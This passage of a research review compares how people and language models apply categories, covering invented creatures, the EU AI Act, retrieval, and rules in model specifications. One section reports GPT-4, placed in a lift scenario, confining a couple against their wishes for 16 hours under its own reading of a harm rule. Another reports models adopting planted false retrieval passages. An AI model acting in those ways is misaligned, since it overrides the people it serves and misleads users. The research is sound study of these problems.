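Asplin also tested kinds that the participants were unlikely to know, such as the hoatzin, a rainforest bird, which the doctors altered to look like a goose. Everyone who judged that an altered animal or plant would have offspring of its original kind did so for both familiar and unfamiliar kinds, so they were applying a general rule about living things. Asplin had first tried animals assembled on a computer from parts of other animals, but a child in the pilot test objected that they weren't real. A model might likewise treat a strange enough morvet as fiction and answer by the conventions of stories.

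### The bird that became an insect

In Lance Rips's experiment, adults read stories, including one in which toxic waste makes a bird-like creature look and act like an insect, but it still mates with its own kind and has bird-like offspring. On average, they rated the changed creature as more typical of an insect but more likely to be a bird. That result became a standard argument that people don't classify things by resemblance alone.

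In *Metamorphosis*, Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007) repeated the experiment with 32 students and 16 short stories. On a scale from 1 (the original kind) to 10 (the new kind), the students rated the changed creature 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for membership. The membership average fell near the middle of the scale mainly because the students disagreed with one another; few were undecided. Twelve consistently judged that the creature had become a member of the new kind, and 20 judged that it had not.

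The gap between typicality and membership also depended on asking the same person both questions. When Hampton and colleagues gave the questions to separate groups, the gap disappeared. Of the 32 students who judged membership, only eight consistently put something deeper before appearance and behaviour. People who have just rated how typical the creature is may feel they should answer the next question differently.

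Still, typicality differs from membership. Hampton found that in ratings of ordinary objects, an item's appearance tended to raise its typicality, while its underlying nature tended to raise the share of people who put it in the category. Given the students' results, researchers comparing models with people should ask the two questions in separate conversations and check how much the human answers vary before treating the average as a standard.

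### Made-up kinds in language models

Experiments on models have mostly used invented kinds to test whether properties carry over from one thing to another. *COMPS* is an early example. One of its tests uses sentences such as "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly" and checks whether the model gives "can fly" a higher probability than when the wug is a penguin. The 22 models tested, the largest with six billion parameters, averaged 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

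Misra and colleagues then added a second invented creature, so that a wug was a robin and a dax was a penguin, and compared the probabilities the models gave to each being able to fly. Accuracy fell to 59.2% when the sentence about the dax came first and to 47.2% when it came between the wug and the conclusion. GPT-J, the largest of the 22 models, did much worse than chance in the second arrangement. It tended to attach the property to the creature mentioned last, even when it had the facts about robins and penguins right. The study had no human comparison, and the models are several generations old. In an experiment on morvets, a model's verdict may likewise depend on which feature the prompt mentions last. Researchers can guard against this by shuffling the order of the features.

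Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023) did the reverse in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, attaching unfamiliar properties to known kinds. People who learn that robins have some obscure property are more willing to extend it to sparrows than to geese. The researchers showed pairs of such arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles to 120 people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked which argument in each pair was stronger. GPT-4 reproduced every pattern that the people showed except one. The exception was that people are less convinced that bees have a property when told that flies and orangutans have it than when told only that flies do, probably because the orangutan suggests that the property isn't special to insects.

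Han and colleagues wrote most of the arguments themselves, but they note that GPT-4's training data probably included the 1990 paper that first described these patterns. A model can't have memorized the answer for an invented property, but it may still remember the theory. The list of vehicles was also fixed in advance and included skateboards and sleds, so the experiment tested how models extend a property from some vehicles to others, not what they count as a vehicle.

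Invented properties can also isolate the effect of a single word. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (2026) tests models with questions such as whether "my bear" has the T9 hormone, given that "all bears", "some bears" or just "bears" have it.

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) have the best control over what a model has already read, because in *Latent Taxonomies* they added invented kinds to the training data. They made up eight entities with names like "bisder" and "ruper" and arranged them in a branching tree, so that closer entities shared more properties. Without mentioning the tree, they mixed sentences about these properties into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models, which have between 70 million and seven billion parameters.

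One extra property, "chubbles bragely", appeared in training only with the bisder. The researchers measured whether the models extended it to the ruper, the bisder's closest relative, more readily than they extended properties of more distant entities:

advantage = log *p*(bisder's property | ruper) − average log *p*(distant entities' properties | ruper)

The advantage was positive, so the models had grouped the entities by what they shared. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, the advantage disappeared. The advantage was also smaller in larger models trained on the same text, perhaps because they could memorise each fact separately and relied less on the groups.

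The prompt could also override the grouping a model had learned in training. The researchers gave models prompts with sentences that implied a different grouping. As the prompt repeated those sentences, the models began to extend new properties according to the new grouping. So if the prompt about morvets includes a few example verdicts on other devices, the model may take its grouping from those examples.

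The experiment provides less evidence about how models weigh real features. "Chubbles bragely" has no meaning, and no property in the tree is a function or a material, so the results can't show whether a model gives more weight to what a thing does than to how it looks.

### Whether models weigh features as people do

The broadest comparison of model and human categories, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), uses familiar things. Its 1,049 items in 34 categories come from classic psychology experiments, including those whose ratings Hampton analysed. The researchers clustered the items by their internal representations in each of more than 40 models and measured how well the clusters matched the human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models reached about 0.55 at their best layer, and BERT-large, a small older model, reached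 0.60.

Agreement about which members of a category are typical was much weaker. Shani and colleagues took people's ratings of, for example, how typical a robin is as a bird, and compared them with how close the model's representations of "robin" and "bird" were. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models. The researchers conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but miss finer distinctions of meaning.

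That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the closeness of two representations doesn't show how a model would answer a question. A model could rank robins above penguins as typical birds when asked, even if its representations don't reflect that ranking. Poor agreement about typicality would not imply wrong classifications either, since Rips's participants rated the changed bird as a typical insect but still leaned towards calling it a bird. The researchers needed access to representations, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

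No published experiment appears to have varied the features of invented objects and compared how much each feature affects classification by people and by recent models. Keil found that, for people older than about nine, a change of appearance matters much more in classifying a coffeepot than a raccoon. A model that weighs features as they do should therefore give appearance more weight for an invented device than for an invented animal, even if both are altered in the same way. A model that gave appearance the same weight in both cases might still agree with people about most ordinary objects and animals, because these usually look like what they are.

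### Beings that might deserve moral concern

The same method works for moral categories. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which 741 people read about an invented AI called Corion. Four versions of the description made Corion autonomous, sentient (able to have feelings), both, or neither. Participants then rated such things as how much of a mind Corion had and how people should treat it. The researchers predicted the strongest reactions to the version with both features and the weakest to the version with neither. Varying the two features separately matters because stories about AI often combine them, and a reader told only that a machine acts on its own may assume that it also has feelings.

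In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), 519 people imagined robots indistinguishable from humans in body and mind, then rated statements such as that it would be wrong to let such a robot die when one could avoid it. If people showed less concern for the robot than for an otherwise identical human, only its origin could explain the difference.

Studies need to ask about moral concern and beliefs about sentience separately. According to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), the two are closely linked among laypeople, but people may care about an AI they don't think is sentient, and may give little moral weight to one they do think is sentient, as many people do with animals.

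These studies tested people, and there seems to be no published equivalent for language models. Testing models would require an extra control, because a model may have learned a stock answer to questions about whether AI systems deserve moral concern, and a new name like Corion wouldn't stop it from giving that answer. Researchers could describe an invented animal with the same autonomy and feelings, and check whether the model gives those traits the same weight.

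### The features a model cites

A model can also state which features mattered to its verdict. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), six models judged 12 moral vignettes, listed the relevant features and divided 100 points among them. These weights are the model's own report, and only changing the features can show what moved its verdict. For the morvet, the regression weights were 45, 27.5 and 15, or 51%, 31% and 17% of their total. A model that produced the table's verdicts but gave the wheels 60 of its 100 points would be giving a poor account of what drove those verdicts.

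A correct answer doesn't guarantee that the model used the right feature either. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) collected 914 rules that OpenAI's o3, Claude and Gemini stated for coloured-grid puzzles. Of these, 158 were correct but not the rules the puzzles' designers had intended.

People's reasons can be just as hard to match with their verdicts. In the first experiment by Hampton and colleagues, the 12 students who judged that the creature had changed kind went by its new look and behaviour every time, yet ten of them sometimes mentioned deeper facts, such as its offspring or the cause of the change. The researchers think these students took the new behaviour as a sign that something inside the creature had changed. But every story in that experiment gave the creature offspring of its original kind, so we cannot tell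 from the students' verdicts how much the offspring mattered. In a later experiment, the researchers left the offspring out, and most participants went by appearance and behaviour alone. Judgments that put the creature's inner nature first were still rare when the offspring were included, so the offspring may have mattered less to the verdicts than to the explanations.

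## Legal and ethical categories applied to technologies newer than the training data

The morvet is an invented device with no properties beyond those in the prompt, so a model can't be wrong about its properties. A real product released after the model's training data ends has other properties. The model may have no information about the product, or may confuse it with an older one, such as last year's product of the same name. Even if the prompt or a web search describes the product, the description may be incomplete or false.

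A wrong verdict can come from wrong facts or from misapplying the category. If a model calls a new parcel robot a vehicle because it has mistaken it for a delivery van, a correct description will fix the error. If the model has a correct description but misreads the rule's definition of "vehicle", more facts about the robot won't help. If it has both right, the definition may still not settle whether the robot is a vehicle, so there may be no mistake to correct.

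### Where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually state a single training cutoff, the date after which nothing is in the training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test built from dated events, found that one model can have several partial cutoffs because different phases of training add knowledge up to different dates. The stated cutoff can be months or years away from the measured one. Smaller models also declined fewer questions about events after their cutoff, which makes them more likely to invent an answer.

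*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) measures a model's knowledge cutoff as the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy on questions about 2015 to 2020. If a model answers 80% of questions about those years correctly and guessing would give 25%, its cutoff is the last quarter above 52.5%. The paper also records when the model stops claiming to know the answers. If the claims continue past the measured cutoff, a user can't rely on the model to say that it has no information about a new product.

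### From a product to a verdict

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans some uses of AI and imposes strict duties on systems it classes as "high-risk". Article 6 defines that class partly by reference to Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment. According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), systems listed in Annex III are high-risk by default. Article 6 then exempts some of them, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but never those that profile people.

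Suppose that, after a model's cutoff, a company launches an invented program called Sorta, which removes duplicate job applications. Someone asks the model whether Sorta is high-risk. The model can go wrong at any of four steps:

1. It needs the facts about Sorta. With nothing in its training data, it may assume that Sorta ranks applicants, as some older recruitment software does.
2. It needs the current rule. A search may return Annex III without the exemption in Article 6, or an old version of the Act.
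3. It has to apply the rule to the facts, which means deciding whether removing duplicates is a narrow procedural task and whether comparing applicants' details amounts to profiling them.
4. It has to turn the result into an answer, which may be yes, no or a request for a missing fact.

If each of the first three steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed about 73% of the time. A right answer doesn't prove that all three succeeded. If Sorta did rank applicants, for example, a model that had never come across the exemption would still correctly call Sorta high-risk.

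The rule can also be newer than the model. The AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, added prohibitions, including one on "nudifier" systems, which make fake nude images of people. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tests models on the AI Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, so it leaves out the Omnibus. A model that relied on the 2024 text would miss the new ban, even if it understood the product well.

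Researchers could separate these failures by asking models about old and new products and adding information one piece at a time. The invented figures below show the share of correct verdicts.

| The prompt contains | Products from before the cutoff | Products from after it |
|---|---|---|
| The name only | 80% | 50% |
| The name and a correct description | 86% | 84% |
| The name, the description and the rule | 91% | 90% |

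Given only a product's name, the model does 30 points worse on new products than on old ones. Adding a description narrows the gap to two points, so the model mainly lacked facts about the new products. Adding the rule improves its verdicts on old and new products alike, which suggests that it remembered the rule imperfectly. In the 9% or 10% of verdicts that still differ from the researchers' answers, either the model misapplied the rule or the researchers' own answer is open to dispute.

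### Retrieval and its limits

The usual remedy for missing facts is retrieval, in which software searches the web or a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. The most direct measurements of how well retrieval works concern news events rather than legal categories.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) paired each of 3,629 questions about dated events with three passages: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a planted false answer, and one containing neither. On the 1,802 questions about events after the models' cutoffs, the six models answered 1.3% to 10% correctly without a passage. They answered 72% to 87% correctly with a true passage, and gave the planted answer 72% to 94% of the time with a false one. GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer for 43% of the earlier events and 92% of the later ones, since it had little knowledge of the later events to check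 the passage against.

Telling a model to check the passage was not a reliable fix. Lai and Huang's checking prompt asked models to judge whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or abstain. On the later events, this prompt raised the rate at which o4-mini adopted false answers from 81% to 94%. It lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate from 72% to 61%, but almost entirely because the model abstained more often, and its accuracy with true passages fell from 72% to 56%. Another prompt warned of misleading passages and told models to put their own knowledge first. On the earlier events, it restored at least 82% of the correct answers lost under the checking prompt. That advice is less useful for Sorta, because the model has no knowledge of it.

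A language model will often rely on the maker's own web page for information about a product newer than its training data. The AI Act partly justifies this, because it defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider states in instructions and sales materials. But a company that wants to avoid the Act's duties on high-risk systems has a reason to describe a program that ranks applicants as one that only sorts them.

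### Tests on the EU AI Act

Virgolin and colleagues, who work for a company that organised a public challenge, put 110 open questions about the Act to eight systems, including five purpose-built assistants, GPT-5.5 with web search and GPT-5.5 with retrieval. Both GPT-5.5 versions met every marking criterion on about 89% of the questions. The version with web search cited 99% of the expected articles and annexes, but only 90% when it also had to give the right subdivision. That difference matters for Sorta because the exemption is in a single paragraph of Article 6.

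The question that systems failed most often, which was almost identical to the one about Sorta, was whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for an Annex III use is high-risk. The marking criterion required a clear no. GPT-5.4 marked each of 16 answers three times, and 45 of the 48 judgments were fails, typically because the system had answered "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues accept that the criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference. The criterion is also legally doubtful, because the question leaves out whether the system profiles people, which would make it high-risk regardless of its other functions. "Not necessarily" is a reasonable answer when that fact is missing, so this result is weak evidence that the systems misapplied the category.

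The evidence is clearer for a question about a contractor that runs a region's gas supply, adapts a vendor's AI system and puts it into service under its own brand. The answer should have covered the duties of both the system's provider and its deployer, but 39 of 48 judgments were that it did not.

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, had Mistral Small 3.2, an openly available model, sort 339 short descriptions of AI systems into four risk levels using retrieved articles of the Act. They report F1, which combines recall (the share of a category's members that the model found) with precision (the share of the model's labels for that category that were right).

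| Risk level | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 89% | 86% | 0.87 |
| High | 88% | 82% | 0.85 |
| Limited | 88% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 29% | 97% | 0.45 |

The model labelled many minimal-risk systems "limited". Some of that confusion arises because the EU AI Act doesn't define a "limited risk" class. Virgolin and colleagues mark down answers that use the term without noting this, and *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* counts only three levels. An answer that one test requires could therefore lose points in the other.

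The labels are also uncertain. Another language model wrote each description to fit a risk level chosen in advance, and Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate the results. One system, written as an example of a prohibited one, shows "barely perceptible visual prompts" to sell subscription upgrades. The Act bans subliminal techniques, but the researchers point out that it does not specify how faint a prompt must be to count as one.

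Other work on classifying systems under the Act offers demonstrations rather than measurements. *TAI Scan Tool* (2025) tried a retrieval program on scenarios based on the Act's articles. *Let's have a chat with the EU AI Act* (2025) showed a chatbot answering example questions and described evaluation by legal experts as a possible approach.

### When the experts disagree

A test of classification needs to measure how far experts agree, since a model can't agree perfectly with people who disagree with one another. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a related task, judging whether a high-risk system complies with the Act. GPT-4.1 Mini wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented systems, such as tools for credit scoring and exam supervision. Three legal experts from a team of six rated each excerpt from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to comply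 with a given article. Ten models then rated the same excerpts with the article in the prompt. Because the prompt supplied both the facts and the rule, the test measures how well models apply a rule and gives little evidence about the effect of the training cutoff.

The experts' agreement was 0.651, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues consider this too low for strong conclusions. One credit-scoring excerpt received ratings of 1, 5 and 5. One expert tended to rate harshly and another leniently, and without those two the figure would have been 0.786.

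Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the experts' median rating, at 0.863, and was within one point of it on all but seven excerpts. This doesn't show that it was better than the experts, because the two figures use different measures and a median of three people smooths out individual quirks. A fairer test would compare the model and each expert with the median of the other experts. The median also hides disagreement among the experts. A model that rated the credit-scoring excerpt 1 would be four points from the median, although one expert also rated it 1.

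Disagreement among experts changes what a model's error rate means. Suppose three experts classify a set of new products, agreeing on 70% and splitting two to one on 30%. A fourth expert who agrees with the others on the first group and sides with the majority on two-thirds of the second will match the majority on 90% of all the products. A model marked wrong on 10% of the products would be doing as well as the fourth expert.

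Disagreement among experts doesn't explain errors that go mostly in one direction. OpenAI's o3-mini rated excerpts as more compliant than the median expert did in 54% of cases and as less compliant in only 2%.

### Before and after the cutoff

No published study appears to compare how models apply a legal category to technologies from before and after their training cutoff. The closest comparison is in genetics, where experts use codes with written criteria to record what the evidence shows about a gene variant. *CGBench* (2025) split its cases at November 2024, the latest cutoff among the models compared. GPT-4o's suggestions included the experts' code in 44% of the earlier cases and 27% of the later ones.

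The paper calls the drop modest, but its size is uncertain because the margins of error imply only about 15 later cases, of which GPT-4o got four right. According to *TiEBe* (2025), a set of questions about world events, GPT-4o's reported cutoff is October 2023, so some of the "earlier" cases were also new to it. This would make the drop look smaller than it was.

Other tasks show little or no drop. In *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026), models ranked possible targets for new drugs, and their scores changed by −0.007 after the cutoff, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Test of Time* (2025) found stable accuracy on generated mathematics and physics questions. A model can work out many such answers without having read about the particular case, and the same should hold for applying a legal category once the prompt fully describes the product. But according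 to the drug study, a real drop might not show up because cutoff dates are approximate and organisations announce trials before they start. Companies also announce products early, so a model may have read about Sorta before its launch.

Leakage, where a model gets the answer by some route other than reasoning, can also distort these comparisons. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), researchers told a model to use only information from before the ruling in a 2018 US appeal case. The model predicted the outcome with complete certainty, and all five claims in its explanation described the court's decision. Restricting the search by date still let in later information. Asking each question without any passage, as Lai and Huang did, helps show what a model already remembers.

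The text that researchers supply may also contain the answer. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested models on classifying court decisions whose text often names the category. A keyword search alone identified the form of Dutch decisions with 96% accuracy, compared with 50% for always choosing the more common form. When Ovcharov masked the category names, one model's accuracy fell from 100% to 52%, while Claude Sonnet 5's hardly changed. A test on Sorta would need the same masking, because the maker's website may already state whether the product is high-risk. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) describes a similar problem in predicting court outcomes, where most of the available texts are judgments that courts wrote after deciding the case.

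### Crypto-assets and brain organoids

Cryptocurrencies raised a similar question a decade ago. US law treats an investment of money in an enterprise as a security if the buyer expects to profit from other people's efforts. European rules use other tests, such as whether the buyer has a legal claim against an identifiable issuer, according to *Crypto-asset Taxonomy for Investors and Regulators* (2026). The same token may therefore belong to different categories under US and European law.

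For *Large Language Models in Cryptocurrency Securities Cases* (2023), Trozze, Kleinberg and Davies gave GPT-3.5 the facts of real cases and asked which laws someone might have broken. The laws it suggested tended to be correct, but it missed other violations, and the researchers judged its legal reasoning weak. They did not ask whether a token was a security, and the model may have read about the cases in training. An earlier study they review avoided that risk by using invented statutes, and GPT-3 did even worse on these than on real ones. No published test appears to have compared recent models' classifications of particular tokens with court rulings.

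No study seems to have tested how language models apply rules to brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells, or to stem-cell models of embryos. Koplin and Savulescu (2020), in *Moral Limits of Brain Organoid Research*, argue that questions about organoids' moral status fall outside existing regulations. According to the review *Brain Organoids*, some scientists hold that organoids deserve no new moral status, while others want closer supervision as the tissue develops new functions. A recent language model's training data probably includes much of this debate, so the lack of an agreed answer matters more here than the training cutoff.

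Consent would be easier to test than moral status, because there is a written text to apply. *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence* discusses how consent from cell donors could cover systems that use living brain tissue to compute. Researchers could show a model and members of ethics committees the same consent form, in which a donor allows the use of skin cells "for medical research". They could ask each separately whether the form covers growing brain tissue and connecting it to a computer, and compare the model's answers with the distribution of the members' answers.

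## Rules written to govern language models

Language models at most help people apply statutes, but AI developers also write rules for the models themselves, in documents called specifications. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, calls its specification a constitution, and OpenAI has published a Model Spec. These documents use words such as "harmful" and "objective", whose limits are at least as unclear as those of "vehicle".

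### How a principle becomes a training signal

Anthropic researchers introduced the best-known method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe how it works:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests that invite harmful replies.
2. A copy of the model criticises each reply in the light of one principle, drawn at random.
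3. The first model rewrites the reply, and steps 2 and 3 repeat with other principles.
4. The developer trains a new model on the rewritten replies.
5. The new model writes pairs of replies, and a model acting as grader picks the one that better follows a randomly drawn principle.
6. The developer uses these choices for reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards replies the grader would prefer.

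Suppose the principle is to minimise harm and a user wants a joke about a colleague's lisp. At step 2, a critic that takes "harm" to mean physical injury will find nothing to correct, while one that includes hurt feelings will flag the joke. At step 3, the model has to interpret the critique, and may soften the joke or drop it. At step 5, the grader interprets the principle again, and may read it differently from the critic. He and colleagues also point out that the method never checks whether the principle applies to the case.

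Step 6 then turns the grader's choices into numbers. A common formula gives each reply a score *r* and sets the probability that the grader prefers reply A to reply B at 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*ᴀ − *r*ʙ))). If the grader prefers the gentler joke 95% of the time, its score is 2.94 higher. If the grader switches between meanings of "harm" and prefers the gentler joke only 60% of the time, its score is only 0.41 higher, about a seventh as large a difference. The model learns little about harm from such pairs, and other differences between the replies, such as length, can easily matter more.

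Other training methods change the step at which a rule is interpreted. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that breaks a specification into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains profanity", and rewards replies according to the answers. Another method, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason through the specification before it replies, so the model has to interpret any unclear words itself in each new conversation.

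He and colleagues illustrate the problem with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. In 2024 they told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift during a deadly epidemic, and that a couple who seemed unaware of the lockdown insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside. It noted that imprisoning them could also count as harm, but it judged the virus to be worse, and it still refused to open the doors after 16 hours in the scenario. The rule against harm could justify either choice, and nobody had told GPT-4 which harm to put first. One conversation can't show how often a model would keep the doors shut.

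### Measuring disagreement among readers

He and colleagues measure how unclear a rule is by asking a panel of readers whether a reply complies with it. If a share *p* of the panel says yes, the disagreement is the entropy

*D* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel splits evenly. In a panel of five, a single dissenter gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

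Researchers reworded 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution as commands beginning "Your response must". Five open models from 2024 and 2025 (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) then judged replies from real ChatGPT conversations against these rules. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The models split in 94% of conversations over the rule that a reply must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and fair treatment, and in 24% over the rule that it must oppose torture and slavery.

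Some of this disagreement is probably about whether a rule requires anything of a particular reply, and has little to do with vague words. Most people don't ask ChatGPT about equality. If a user wants help with a spreadsheet, a strict reader may find that the reply fails to recognise a right to equality, while a lenient one may find it fine because the subject never came up, even though both agree on what equality is.

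A yes-or-no panel can't express that a rule leaves a case open. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, get around this by asking each reader two questions, whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. Their example is the policy "students cannot use AI for their homework" and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. A reader scores 1 for "permits", 0 for "prohibits" and 0.5 for answering no to both questions. If *x̄* is the average score, the disagreement is

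*d* = 4*x̄*(1 − *x̄*)

If all ten readers answer no to both questions, *x̄* is 0.5 and *d* is 1. If five readers answer "permits" and five "prohibits", *d* is again 1. Dong and colleagues can tell these situations apart because *d* is the sum of two parts, one for the indecision of individual readers and one for the differences between them. Indecision accounts for all of *d* in the first situation, and differences account for all of it in the second. The distinction matters when repairing the policy, because undecided readers need a rule that covers the case, while divided readers have each found a rule in the text and need to know which is right.

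### Constraining the reader or rewriting the rule

Courts face the same problem, and He and colleagues borrowed two of the legal system's solutions. Judges follow conventions, called canons, for reading statutes, and legislatures and agencies rewrite statutes that cause problems.

For the first remedy, the researchers adapted 12 strategies from a handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. One is to keep to the ordinary meaning of the words, and another is to serve the rule's purpose. These two approaches conflict in the guide-dog cases. Other strategies are narrower, such as treating a list as complete or assuming every word adds something. The researchers gave all five models the same strategy and measured average disagreement over 5,000 conversations, using the five rules on which the panel had disagreed most.

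| The reply must | No strategy | Best strategy | Worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

A shared strategy nearly always reduced disagreement, but often only slightly, and no strategy was best for every rule. Treating lists as complete helped most with the rules on equality and human control, and least with the rule on assumptions about the user. Even the best strategy left much disagreement, either because the models applied it differently or because it didn't settle the point in dispute.

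Narrow and broad readings of a rule often lead to opposite verdicts, so the choice of strategy affects the outcome. Leaving the strategy unspecified affects it too, because all five models leaned on average towards the broad reading when the two conflicted and nobody told them how to read the rule.

For the second remedy, the researchers had a small model rewrite five rules. The panel was now a single model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, which judged each reply 12 times, once under each strategy. In one version, the small model saw conversations on which the panel had disagreed and proposed ten new wordings per round, and the researchers kept the wording that produced the least disagreement. In the other, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for low disagreement and, with a weight of 20%, for staying close to the original text. The table shows the best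 revisions that most human reviewers accepted as faithful.

| Original: the reply must | Revision: the reply must | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
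| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people checked whether the revisions kept the rules' original meaning. A majority accepted only one of the five revisions from the first version of the experiment. One revision had turned the rule about long-term risks into a demand for an original "song or rhyme" that teaches good behaviour. The panel could easily agree on whether a reply contained a song, so this revision met the goal the researchers had set for the procedure. A penalty for straying from the original text prevented most such results.

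Three of the accepted revisions also changed what the rule requires, by replacing a duty to do something with a ban on doing the opposite. Under a duty to oppose torture, it was unclear whether the rule applied to a reply about a spreadsheet. Such a reply plainly doesn't condone torture, so the new wording removes that doubt, which may well have been the intended effect. But a model that stays silent when a user praises torture may now comply, though it would have broken the old rule.

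Different models may disagree about a rule even when its score from this panel is low. The five models disagreed more about the rule on equality than about any other, yet it was among the most stable of the 56 when one model read it in 12 ways, with a disagreement of at most 0.029. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) also reports less agreement between models than within one. Two models applying the same principles to pairs of replies favoured the same reply 72.2% of the time, while a single model that repeated the task agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Rewriting the principles to make them less ambiguous did not significantly improve the agreement between models.

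### Stress-testing a specification

He and colleagues tested one rule at a time, but a specification contains many, and they can conflict. Zhang and colleagues looked for such conflicts. They began with 3,307 values that researchers had found expressed in Claude's conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, three models (Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) wrote a user request that forced a choice between the two values, then two more versions in which the user clearly favoured one of them. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will "definitely" halve costs, with no caveats. After removing failed attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 requests.

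Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. For each of the two values in a request, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible replies, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and placed the 12 replies on it. The disagreement score is the larger of the two values' standard deviations. If six replies score 6 and six score 3 on a value, its standard deviation is 1.5, and the researchers counted disagreement scores of 1.5 or more as high. Most of the models differed substantially on more than 70,000 of a varied subset of about 300,000 requests.

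The researchers then asked whether disagreement points to faults in a specification. They used OpenAI's April 2025 Model Spec and the five OpenAI models, which OpenAI trains to follow it. Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the whole document and judged whether each reply complied. A reply failed if a majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous. The table gives the results for 1,000 requests of each type.

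| The five OpenAI models | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The second row is not surprising, because five very different replies are more likely to include a bad one. The last row is more informative. When replies vary widely, at least one should be acceptable, so if all five fail, the document may leave no acceptable reply. When Zhang and colleagues sorted requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed, the share on which all five failed rose from 0.7% where they disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most.

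Describing disagreement as a strong predictor is fair given the 13-fold increase, but less so given the absolute rate. Even among the requests that caused the most disagreement, at least one model complied with the specification nine times out of ten. Disagreement is therefore a good way to choose which requests a developer should inspect, but weak evidence that any particular request has exposed a fault. Models that share a specification may also disagree because one is smaller or older than another.

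The result depends heavily on how the graders interpreted the document. Pairs of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of replies. When a single grader's objection was enough to fail a reply, all five models failed on 49.4% of the most disputed requests, five times the rate under majority vote. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied one. The o3 grader passed the reply because it contained no falsehoods. Claude Sonnet 4 failed it because leaving out established theories conflicted with the requirement to be factual.

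On some of the disputed requests, the principles appear to contradict each other. The Model Spec tells models to "assume best intentions" and also restricts dangerous information. If a user asks for something that could serve either research or an attack, a refusal breaks the first principle and an answer breaks the second. Zhang and colleagues call this a logical inconsistency, but they also trace it to a gap, since the document doesn't list the risk in question among its restrictions. The Model Spec would have to list the missing risk or state which principle takes priority, because a sharper definition of "best intentions" would not resolve the conflict.

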